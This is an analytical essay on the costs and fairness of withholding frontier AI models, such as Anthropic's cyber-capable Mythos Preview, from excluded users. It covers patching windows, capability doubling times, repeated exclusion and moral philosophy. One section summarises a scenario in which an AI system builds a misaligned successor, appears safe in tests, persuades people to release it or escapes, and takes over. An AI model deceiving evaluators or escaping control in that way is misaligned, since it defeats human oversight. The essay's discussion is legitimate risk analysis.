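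Companies patched their own code faster than maintainers patched open-source code, and they didn't need Mythos Preview to do it. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Maintainers had by then patched 97 of the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies repair their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. So a company with engineers lost less from not having Mythos Preview than the model's capability would suggest, and the volunteers' lack of time limited how much the model could help everyone else.

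According to its April launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic initially gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with $100 million in usage credits. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but credits don't pay volunteers to review patches, and The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. In August, SecurityWeek reported a new $35 million fund, also in credits, for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Its purposes include patching live flaws in widely used projects, according to TNW (2026), which published its report on 21 August, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

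Few hospitals and utilities were in Glasswing before Anthropic's June expansion, and those that joined then had less than three months before the open model arrived. With the averages in the worked example, a three-month window lowers the chance of protection in time from 50% to 41%, and a hospital or waterworks is likely to take longer than four months to protect itself. Anthropic gave no figures for repairs in these industries. The wider programme of vetted access opened on 6 October, too late to give its new members a lead over attackers with GLM-5.3, though it may still have given them a better model.

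### Ending the window when the repairs are finished

Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise finish the work. A fixed date is easy to announce, but it may come before defenders are ready or keep excluded users waiting after they are.

The formula can estimate what defenders and excluded users could gain if withholding ended when repairs were complete instead of on a fixed date. The estimates here use the averages from the worked example and assume that withholding also ends whenever attackers get a substitute. With a fixed date of five months, defenders finish in time about 50% of the time, and exclusion lasts 3.2 months on average. With the repair milestone, the chance rises to 56%, and average exclusion falls to 2.2 months because excluded users get the model as soon as the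 work is done. In practice, a developer might not know that attackers have a substitute, since it would notice a rival's public release but might never learn of a theft.

Deadlines also make people work faster, as the disclosure literature shows. If removing the deadline raises the average deployment time from four months to five, the chance of success drops back to 50% and the gain in protection disappears. Some participants would even have reason to go slowly. A security firm can market its exclusive access as an advantage for as long as that access stays exclusive, and Commey notes that a developer keeps its revenue from controlled access whether or not the restriction improves security.

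If Anthropic had promised to wait until every flaw it had reported was patched, 4,458 would still have been unpatched on 2 November. At the pace since May, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to patch them, even if nobody reported another flaw. A workable milestone would be much narrower, for example fixing the critical flaws in the fifty most widely used shared programs and installing those fixes on most of the machines that run them.

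Anthropic made general release conditional on the readiness of its own safeguards. Those safeguards limit what customers can do with Anthropic's model, but they don't protect unpatched servers once someone else publishes an equivalent model.

The old disclosure convention combines a fixed deadline with a condition based on repairs. The 90-day limit keeps pressure on the vendor, an early patch shortens the wait, and the 45 days after the patch give users time to install it. A developer could also end a restriction once a narrow set of repairs is complete, with a fixed date as a limit and a review if a rival releases a comparable model first. Someone independent would have to count the repairs, because on 2 November Anthropic's dashboard showed almost three times as many as its ledger.

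## What happens when short periods of withholding are repeated?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. Excluded users got something close to it in late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. But Anthropic had given selected partners a stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June, so excluded users were still behind those partners.

Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, and each model can do tasks twice as long as the last. Vetted users get each model immediately, and everyone else gets an equivalent five months later.

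| Month | Longest tasks for vetted users | Longest tasks for excluded users | Excluded users' share of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 25% |
| 9 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 50% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 25% |
| 13 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 25% |
| 17 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

Nobody waits more than five months for any of these abilities, but excluded users never catch up. They have access to half the frontier level for three months out of every four, and to a quarter of it for the month after each new model. The gap in hours also keeps growing, from two in month 9 to eight in month 17.

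If capability doubles smoothly every D months, excluded users who are L months behind the frontier have 2^(−L/D) of its capability. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of five, that is 2^(−1.25), or about 42%. This is also the geometric average of the shares in the table.

### What is doubling

The doubling applies to a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Testers measure length by how long a human expert would take. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A user at 42% of the frontier can therefore hand over tasks 42% as long, but won't necessarily find 42% as many flaws.

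The four-month figure comes from AISI's reading of data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both cyber trends, but AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster one. The two models succeeded so often on AISI's longest tasks that the tests could barely measure their abilities.

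Those tests limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

| Doubling time | Basis | Share of frontier, 3-month lag | 5-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
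| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 77% | 65% | 35% |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 64% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 months | METR's software tasks, as AISI reads them | 59% | 42% | 13% |
| 2.94 months | AISI's February estimate, corrected for larger budgets | 49% | 31% | 6% |

The larger budgets also increase the advantage of having the newest model. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model that AISI tested had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, a third of the frontier's two hours. With 50 million tokens, its horizon was about four hours, or 29% of the frontier's 14. A wealthy vetted user may therefore be further ahead than standard tests suggest.

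These shares depend only on the lag and the doubling time, and estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of 10% in a four-month doubling time would put the share for excluded users between 38% and 45%.

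It is harder to say how much they miss with 42% of the time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. So having 42% of the horizon may be nearly as good as having all of it when the horizon is short, but probably not when it is ten hours.

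Benchmarks may also exaggerate the gap in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasters' extrapolations from benchmarks with data on research tasks inside two AI companies. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If useful capability doubled only every ten months, excluded users who were five months behind would have 71% of the capability available to users with access.

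### When being behind matters in itself

The museum with the old booking software needs only a model good enough to check that software. Once it has that model, it loses nothing when a developer withholds a better one. Repeated withholding adds little to the losses of users like this, because each of their tasks is delayed only once.

A security consultancy that bids against a vetted rival, however, may have tools four times as good as last year's and still lose, because the customer will choose the firm with better tools. Similarly, a small government negotiating a trade agreement gains little from a model that drafts good proposals if the other side can use its own model to predict which ones the government would give up.

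Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that rivalry between firms, and between attackers and defenders, means they need the best AI. Falling prices don't help, because they make last year's capability cheap while the frontier gets more expensive. He expects new models to go first to the US security agencies, then to trusted American firms, then to other approved customers, and finally to the public. Everyone would get unrestricted use of a model only when the next generation had already started through the same sequence.

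In security, whether lagging behind the frontier puts a defender at a disadvantage depends on the attacker. If a hospital and a small-time extortionist both rely on open models, they are equally far behind, so the lag doesn't disadvantage the hospital. But if the attacker is a state agency with a stolen frontier model, the hospital is behind, and its defences can become less effective even as its tools improve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a related point in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models changes the risks for all organisations.

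Whether a shorter lag reduces excluded users' losses in proportion depends on the kind of loss. The next table shows the effect of cutting the lag from twelve months to three, assuming that a new model doubles capability every four months. The middle row treats growth as smooth.

| What the loss depends on | Twelve-month lag | Three-month lag | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wait for a fixed ability | 12 months | 3 months | 75% |
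| The shortfall from the frontier | 87.5% | 41% | 54% |
| The share of time spent behind | 100% | 75% | 25% |

If the safety value falls by three quarters, it falls at the same rate as the museum's losses but much faster than the consultancy's. Cutting the lag from twelve months to five would not help someone who loses whenever a rival is ahead, because the next model would still arrive before the previous lag ended.

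### Whether early access compounds

Repeated lags can also compound a firm's lead. Suppose a vetted firm and its rival start at the same size, and the vetted firm grows 2% a month faster whenever it has the better model. After a single five-month lag it is 10% larger, and it keeps that lead once both have the model. If each lag is longer than the interval between models, the vetted firm always has the better model and is twice its rival's size after three years. With three-month lags it is still 71% larger, because it has the better model for 27 of the 36 months.

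The 2% figure is made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. Leicht warns that countries could divide into haves and have-nots, with lasting differences in wealth and safety, but he reasons from economics and history without data on firms that had early access. The restricted models of 2026 are too recent to show whether early access leads to a lasting market position. Customers may stay with the firm that served them first or leave as soon as a competitor offers the same thing for less.

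The evidence is better for AI research, where a company uses its newest model to build the next one. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main result, that capabilities on Anthropic's own index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The same calculation for all developers gave 1.4 times. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

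Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because computing power also drives progress. If labour and experiments matter equally in improving algorithms, and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers' labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Its productivity would then have to keep rising to hold the new pace, because the easy ideas would run out sooner. Cotra still thinks the gains could compound very quickly, and Mowshowitz (2026),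 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Some of the work is still hard to automate, though. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so a company's lead may compound less than its coding speed suggests.

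If the doubling time did fall from four months to two, a five-month lag would leave excluded users at 18% of the frontier. Rivals would probably speed up too, which would shorten the lag. So far the lag has been getting shorter, but capability has also been doubling faster, so open models have not gotten closer to the frontier in capability. At the midpoints of the ranges AISI measured, open models were at 50% of the frontier in 2025, when the lag and the doubling time were both eight months, and at 44% in July 2026, when the lag was five and a half months and the doubling time was 4.7 months.

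### The case against delaying public release

The developer's own staff are best placed to benefit from compounding, because they have a model before any vetted user does. Anthropic was using a first version of Mythos internally by 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Project Glasswing. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), is mainly about this gap and argues that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

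The main risk in the essay is that an AI system, or a few people who control one, will take over. Testing each model and withholding it from the public until it is safe would come too late to prevent this, because the model a company uses internally builds the next one and so shapes its goals. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with the wrong goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to that successor. According to the essay, people probably couldn't hold back such a system anyway, since it might appear safe in tests, persuade people to release it, or escape.

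Delay also causes harm in this account. While the public uses older models, a small group has the strongest ones, which concentrates power. People outside the company see only what the older models can do, so they are slower to understand the danger and respond to it. They also can't use the newest models for safety research or to improve public debate and coordination. Giving access only to selected partners, as Glasswing does, misses most of these benefits. The essay's other concern is laws that attach duties to public release. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model, which could delay the release without slowing what happens inside the company.

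METR's redactions lend some support to the point about public understanding, because even invited evaluators couldn't tell the public most of what had persuaded them. Releasing the models sooner would show people what the models can do, but not how much they speed up Anthropic's research.

The essay concedes that delay helps against misuse in the near term but is more doubtful about later years. It argues that the worst weapons may come from technologies that future AI systems invent, in which case handling the whole transition well matters more than having a few extra months to patch software. This is the weakest part of the case, because it assumes that earlier public release would make society handle the transition better. The author thinks the largest harm from release may be that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or train on its answers, which would shorten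 the leader's lead and bring dangerous systems sooner. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this harm but is "far from confident".

The essay's argument is strongest for models that can do much of a company's research, and for those it favors public release even before internal use. It is weaker against withholding a narrow function, such as the exploit-building that separates Mythos 5 from Fable 5, because the public can learn most of what a model can do without that function, and the company gains little power over anyone except in cybersecurity.

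### The defenders' lead is renewed too

After a single delay, attackers eventually have the same tools as the defenders, but if developers withhold every new model for five months, attackers who rely on open models also stay permanently behind. In the first table, the model that attackers get in month 9 can find only flaws that vetted defenders have been able to look for since month 4, and by then the defenders have had a stronger model for a month. AISI likewise describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed models.

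The essay considers a strategy of this kind, in which developers keep the gap wide so that defenders always have as large an advantage as possible. It objects that the strategy is expensive and takes discipline. With a four-month doubling time, if a developer that normally waits a year releases everything at once, the public frontier jumps eightfold overnight. With a five-month lag, it jumps by a factor of 2.4, so short, regular delays are less dangerous to abandon.

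Repetition can also reduce the setup needed for each delay. In the earlier example, setting up a restriction lost 20 units and each month gained 6, so a single three-month delay lost 2 units overall. If the same criteria and staff serve nine models in a row, the setup loss averages just over 2 units per model, and each three-month delay gains almost 16.

Each new model brings a new head start, but not more people to make repairs. Suppose each model reveals 1,000 flaws in shared software, and maintainers can fix 600 before the next one arrives. After three models, 1,200 known flaws are still open. Glasswing's open-source backlog grew in the same way. The value of each head start may also decline for a more encouraging reason, if the first few models find most of the old flaws and leave fewer for later ones. In both cases, exclusion does as much harm in the ninth round as in the first.

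### Who bears the cost each time

A repaired browser protects nearly everyone who uses it, including people the AI developer denied access to its model. The losses from exclusion fall on a smaller group, and largely on the same members each time. Anthropic did give more organisations access during 2026, but an organisation that was too small or obscure to get one model will usually be excluded from the next.

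Suppose a developer admits 10% of applicants to each of nine models over three years. If it selects them by size, the same 90% miss all nine, but if it draws lots afresh for each model, only 39% do. Both methods exclude the same number of applicants from each model, and the total benefit is the same if the applicants they admit repair equally well, but the losses may differ a great deal. A consultancy can recover from one bad season, whereas three years of losing bids may close it. Adding up the losses from nine five-month delays as though each had affected a different firm could therefore understate the harm to a firm that suffers all nine. Whether repeated exclusion is also more unfair is a separate question.

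Choosing firms by lottery would sometimes harm security, because the developer would leave out the maker of a major operating system and admit a firm whose repairs protect only itself. A developer could reserve most places for makers of widely used software and draw the rest by lot from applicants who pass its security checks. That would let more organisations use a frontier model at some point, but a firm with one turn in nine would still spend most of its time competing against firms that have every model.

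## Does a shorter exclusion wrong people less?

A developer refuses a small security firm access to a restricted model. The firm loses less work if the exclusion lasts three months rather than twelve. But the developer has refused the firm in either case, and if part of the wrong lies in the refusal itself, a shorter exclusion may not reduce that part.

Suppose a refusal counts as 6 units of unfairness however long it lasts, and each month of exclusion adds 1 unit. Shortening an exclusion from twelve months to three then halves the unfairness, from 18 units to 9, while a safety value that builds up steadily falls by three quarters. The fixed part matters even more when a developer withholds one model after another. If each refusal is a new wrong, nine separate three-month exclusions come to 81 units, whereas one 27-month exclusion comes to 33. Without the fixed part, both come to 27. Nobody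 can measure such units, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether anything like the fixed part exists.

### What people lack, and for how long

On a distributive view, inequality is unfair when some people have less of something valuable than others and nothing justifies the difference. An excluded user's complaint then depends on how much they lack and for how long. But philosophers who hold this view disagree about the period over which to compare people.

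Most egalitarian views compare complete lives. Three months is about 0.3% of an eighty-year life, so an engineer who gets a model three months late and then catches up has almost no complaint. Someone who loses a business because they went a week without the model has a serious complaint, because their whole life goes worse. The comparison also includes everything else people have. A well-paid banker without access may still have a better life overall than a volunteer who has it. Excluding the banker would then make their lives slightly more equal.

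The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objected that this approach can accept great inequality at any one time. In one example from the debate, a city's old people live in miserable retirement homes while its young people live in comfortable flats. Everyone spends the same number of years in each, so their complete lives are equal, yet the city seems unjust. In another, two castes take turns ruling each other for twenty years at a time. Larry Temkin, who worked on the same problem in the 1980s, compared two people whose lives go equally well in total but who are unequal in every period they share.

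McKerlie described an alternative, the "simultaneous segments view", which measures the inequality between people at each time and adds it up. Suppose a developer gives one firm a model from January to June and another firm the same model from July to December. Judged only by total access, this isn't unfair, because each firm had the model for six months. The segments view adds the two periods of inequality together, so they don't cancel out.

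The two views also differ on compensation. If only totals matter, the developer can make up for an exclusion by giving the firm extra access later. On the segments view, the extra access creates a second inequality, this time in the firm's favor, and nothing makes up for the first.

The segments view depends on how long a segment is, and there seems to be no good reason to prefer one length. In the example, the firms are equal if the segment is a year, but unequal in all twelve segments if it is a month. If segments are very short, a developer is unfair if it sends one firm its password an hour before another. A complete life is a less arbitrary unit, and it lets us take account of what people had and chose earlier. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who defends the complete-lives view, suggests that the city and the castes disturb us for reasons other than equality, such as freedom or community.

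People who find both views too rigid can take a more modest position. In *Dimensions of Equality*, McKerlie (2009) argues that egalitarian values can reasonably apply to people at particular times as well as to whole lives. One of these values is priority, which gives extra weight to helping those who are badly off. On this view, a hospital with an intruder on its network in May has a strong claim to help that month, even if it is richer than most hospitals over the decade.

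For a single exclusion, these views differ little on how unfairness changes with time. Three months of inequality is a quarter as much as twelve, and if the loss builds up steadily, the effect on a whole life is also a quarter as large. On a distributive view, no part of the unfairness stays the same however long the exclusion lasts. The unfairness is proportional to the length of the wait unless the losses are not, as when the wait makes someone miss a deadline.

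Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, argue that selective restriction lacks moral justification. They are mainly concerned with access that depends on money as energy and computing run short. People who can pay can then use AI to do things that others spent years learning to do, so unequal access leads to unequal opportunity. This does less damage if it lasts a few months than if it is permanent.

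Crowcroft and colleagues' other argument doesn't depend on how long the exclusion lasts. AI companies train their models on texts, images and research that the public produced, so a company that restricts access to those models privatises the benefits of public knowledge. If the public has a share in the model, even a week's exclusion keeps people from something that is partly theirs. However, they also point out that patents and copyrights expire, which returns the work to the public. On those terms, patent holders can exclude others for up to about twenty years, much longer than five months. A public share in the training data also doesn't settle whether everyone should have a tool for breaking into hospital computer systems.

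### Being ranked, and depending on someone else's decision

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that philosophers had paid too much attention to how much each person has. Political movements for equality had mostly fought against rankings that let supposedly superior people exclude, command and despise the rest. On her relational view, people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions to the other by principles both can accept.

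Anderson was criticising the theory that society should compensate people for bad luck. She imagines the state sending each cheque with a letter explaining why the person qualifies, which tells the untalented, for example, that nobody much values what they can do. She thinks any self-respecting citizen would find this insulting, and that leaving out the letter wouldn't solve the problem because the policy would still rest on the same contemptuous reasons.

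We can apply the same test to AI. An honest letter from Anthropic to a small bank in April 2026 would have said that too few people depended on the bank's software. That would have been disappointing but not insulting. The June order, by contrast, covered even Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. An honest letter to one of them would have said that her citizenship made her too great a risk, whatever her record. The order lasted less than three weeks, but that would not have made the explanation any less insulting.

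On Deborah Hellman's more exact account, drawing distinctions between people is permissible unless it demeans them, according to *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, a review of her 2008 book. Demeaning someone requires both having power over them and expressing that they are less worthy of concern and respect. What a distinction expresses depends on context and convention, so a rule about a group with a history of mistreatment is more likely to demean. Neither the victim's feelings nor the rule-maker's intentions determine whether a rule demeans people.

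People can therefore suffer this wrong without losing anything or feeling hurt. In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, Hellman (2014) argues that racial segregation wronged even the people who defied it and so were not humiliated by it.

The reviewer rejects Hellman's theory and thinks an act wrongs someone only if it violates a right or treats the person unfairly, which demeaning someone need not do. The reviewer's test case is a custom in which black men tip their hats to white men, who don't return the gesture. If everybody took part willingly and nobody disapproved, the reviewer finds it hard to see whom the custom would wrong. Readers who think it would still wrong the black men have a reason to accept that a refusal can be wrong even when the person refused loses nothing. If the reviewer is right, though, we should expect the unfairness of an exclusion to shrink with its effects.

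A different relational complaint is about dependence. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, identifies freedom with not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a free person in this tradition as someone who can look others in the eye without fear or deference. On this view, a vetted user may have as much to complain about as an excluded one. If the developer can withdraw access whenever it likes, the vetted user has to stay on good terms with it.

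The length of any one exclusion hardly affects this complaint. In June the US government showed that it could cut off customers around the world by sending one company a letter, and it kept that power after lifting the order. The spread of open weights helps more than ending an exclusion quickly, because nobody can withdraw a model that runs on its user's own machines. But users are independent only for tasks the open model can do, so a firm that needs the newest model still depends on whoever controls it.

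Dependence of this kind is serious only when people need what the other party controls. A hobbyist who would enjoy using Mythos depends on Anthropic no more than on any shop that won't serve him, but a waterworks that can't protect its pumps without the model is in a much weaker position. Anderson similarly limits her guarantees to goods that citizens need throughout their lives. Access to one company's model probably isn't one of them, though a working hospital might be.

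### Can a restriction exclude people without demeaning them?

If Hellman is right that only demeaning distinctions are wrong in this way, a developer can avoid the wrong by choosing its reasons well and explaining them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind, that access should be narrower and more conditional the more capable and dangerous a system is. Anyone could use a deliberately limited learning system, even anonymously. Researchers would register to use a stronger one, and only vetted organisations would get the most powerful models, for vetted purposes. Under this rule, worry about frontier models would not justify restricting harmless ones.

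This rule ranks models by danger, which insults nobody. But at the highest danger level, somebody still has to choose between applicants, and an independent researcher may never qualify because she isn't an organisation.

How much a short exclusion helps depends on which relational theory is right. In a review of Niko Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) sets out the theory most favourable to short exclusions. Kolodny thinks that people have a claim against standing below others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard, but that "tempering factors" can make an inequality less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. These factors include whether the inequality is episodic, whether people can escape it, and whether it covers only a limited matter. A single three-month exclusion from one function of one model is episodic and limited in scope, and it becomes easier to escape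 once a substitute appears.

This assessment changes when the same firm is excluded repeatedly. If every developer turns a firm away from every new model, its exclusion is ongoing, even if no single exclusion lasts long. On Kolodny's theory, nine short exclusions of one firm could therefore be worse than one short exclusion each of nine firms.

Kolodny sets further conditions on power that people can't easily escape, such as a state's. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023) lists three: impersonal reasons justify the power, officials have no more discretion than those reasons require, and everyone subject to the power has an equal opportunity to influence it. If we apply these to a private developer, Glasswing does fairly well on the first, because Anthropic chose partners by the reach of their software. It does less well on discretion, since Anthropic both set the criteria and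 picked the partners. Excluded users had no formal influence. If the US government ran the vetting, it would answer to its voters, but those voters wouldn't include foreign users such as a bank in Frankfurt.

Kolodny doesn't say which of our interests the claim against inferiority protects, so Sharp doubts that he has explained why hierarchy is bad in itself. If hierarchy is bad only because of what it does to people's freedom and self-respect, the part of the unfairness that doesn't depend on how long the exclusion lasts mostly disappears. A week's exclusion is unlikely to damage anyone's self-respect for long.

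Kolodny's theory also limits who can make a relational complaint. In *Authors Meet The Critics* (2025), he argues that only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority to each other. Most applicants that developers turn away are organisations. A bank can lose money, but on this view it can't be made an inferior. The complaint has to come from a person, such as the bank's security chief or a researcher who works alone.

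A fair procedure needs a way to correct mistakes. In a footnote, Anderson sets three conditions for excluding someone from public discussion. Everyone gets the benefit of the doubt at first, exclusion requires demonstrated grounds, and the excluded person gets a reasonable chance to win back a place. A developer that vets its users reverses the first condition by excluding everyone until they prove themselves. This reversal may be justified because one bad admission could do great harm, but it makes the other two conditions more important. Anderson also insists that nobody should have to grovel for their share, which is relevant when a public agency spends weeks petitioning a company.

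Appeals are less useful when a restriction is shorter. If an appeal takes six weeks, a wrongly refused applicant who appeals at once gets access for 46 weeks of a year-long restriction, or 88% of it. In a thirteen-week restriction, the same applicant gets seven weeks, or 54%. To give the applicant access for 88% of the thirteen weeks, the developer would have to decide the appeal in about ten days. So a shorter restriction may cause less unfairness in total, but appeals may correct a smaller share of it.

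Clear rules don't ensure that people can use the access they win. *After the Award* (2026) looked for hidden entry requirements in programmes that give academics access to AI, and mostly didn't find them. The programmes were generally explicit about who could apply, but often didn't specify who could authorise a group's use, how long access lasted or who was accountable for added participants. A university with established procedures can start quickly, but elsewhere the first researcher to win an award may have to create the procedure after the award period has begun. That delay uses up a larger share of a shorter award.

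A short exclusion can also be evidence of good faith, but only if the developer chose its length. A developer that wanted exclusivity for its own sake would have no reason to end it early, so one that does probably meant what it said about safety. Z.ai chose to publish GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of checks. By contrast, users excluded from Mythos Preview waited for a rival's model, so their wait of under five months reflects Z.ai's speed and shows very little about Anthropic's motives. A better sign of good faith is whether a developer lifts a restriction once the reason for it has gone. When attackers can already download an equivalent model, the safety reason for refusing a small firm is much weaker, and the firm can fairly ask why the refusal continues.

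On Hellman's theory, good faith doesn't settle whether an exclusion wrongs people, because well-meaning people can still demean others. Good faith may matter indirectly, since context affects what a distinction expresses. When a developer excludes nearly everyone and publishes an end date, the refusal is hard to read as a judgement about any particular applicant. An end date does less to soften a rule that singles out one nationality.

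### Does it matter that someone else will supply it?

A developer in a fast-moving field can use its rivals as an excuse for either releasing or withholding a dangerous capability. It can defend release by saying that attackers would soon have got a similar capability from a rival anyway, and defend withholding by saying that the excluded users will soon get one the same way.

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". In one example, a scientist considers a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observes that a hired killer could say the same. Still, Glover finds the argument hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, because if taking the job changes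 nothing, the consequences give no reason to refuse it.

If a rival will release an equivalent model tomorrow, a developer's decision to release or withhold its own hardly changes either the harm from attackers or the loss to excluded users. The developer can't consistently say that this excuses helping attackers but not excluding defenders.

Glover thinks, however, that people are often wrong to believe that their choice makes no difference. He distinguishes two kinds of threshold. One vote either changes the winner of an election or doesn't, whereas one more heater during a power shortage makes everybody's blackout longer, but by too little for anyone to notice. He argues that such tiny harms still count. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No bandit now noticeably harms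 any one villager, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

The spread of AI capabilities involves both kinds of threshold. If an attacker can already build the one exploit they need with an open model, a second model that can build it adds nothing. But cost and convenience are matters of degree. Suppose ten developers each release a model that makes attacks slightly cheaper, and together the releases lead to 1,000 more break-ins a year. By Glover's reasoning, each developer is responsible for about 100 of them, even though no single release seems to matter much.

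Glover notes that a scientist who refuses the job on principle may also slightly change what colleagues find acceptable, and that such effects can build on themselves, which he calls a spiral. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would matter far more than one by an unknown chemist, and Anthropic's position in 2026 was closer to Russell's. OpenAI and Z.ai also restricted some cyber capabilities, though nobody has shown that either was following Anthropic's example. If they were, Anthropic's influence also made things worse for small firms, because several developers were then turning them away.

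Glover thinks the question "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. A fair description of the act has to include the fact that others would do it anyway, and then the question has the same answer as asking about the act's own consequences. Leaving that fact out can lead to disaster, since a state that disarms because every state ought to may be destroyed by those that don't.

Fairness might still give someone a reason to act when the result won't change. Glover allows this when one person's idleness adds to the work of others, as when someone stops helping to push a car uphill. He doesn't think fairness gives a person a reason to vote, because staying at home on election day doesn't add to anyone else's work. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, replies that he has assumed the point at issue, since people who care about fairness think unfairness is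 bad whether or not it burdens anyone. That reply matters to an excluded user who has a good substitute but still thinks the developer treated them unfairly.

### Refusing to be the one who does it

Bernard Williams uses a similar story to criticise judging acts only by their results. In the version given in God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has just taken his doctorate in chemistry and can't easily find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which puts the family under strain. An older colleague offers to help him get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

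If only results matter, George should clearly take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objects that this reasoning has no proper place for George's commitments, though notes from Pomona College (2019) stress that he doesn't say the answer must be wrong. George would have to weigh his lifelong opposition to these weapons as he would weigh anybody else's, and a person who did that wouldn't really have commitments.

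Glover's point about influence is little help here. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* explains that George's situation is relatively private, so his decision is unlikely to set a precedent. A large AI developer's decision is public. George's case is also moving because he has a conscience formed over a lifetime. A company doesn't, but its employees do, and an engineer who has to publish the weights may feel much as George does.

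Glover calls the thought behind such refusals the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. The principle gives a developer a reason not to supply a dangerous capability even if a rival supplies it the next day. A similar principle would give the developer a reason not to exclude people who have done nothing wrong, even if they can get the capability elsewhere, and neither reason gets weaker as the lag gets shorter.

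These reasons can therefore become decisive as the lag shortens. In the earlier example with steady flows and no fixed costs, the net gain from withholding is only about 1.4 units for a week, compared with 72 for a year. A developer that cares even slightly about its own conduct, apart from the results, might then decide on that basis alone.

But the two reasons conflict, because a developer that won't supply a capability has to exclude people from it. One way to choose between them is to treat causing harm as worse than failing to help. Supplying attackers would then be worse than leaving defenders without a model. Glover is sceptical of this distinction, on which the Solzhenitsyn principle depends. He also objects that other people often suffer when somebody refuses to take part in wrongdoing. That could happen if a developer kept its model from everyone after an equivalent had become public.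 Attackers would have the public model, while a government agency whose rules forbid using that model would have neither.

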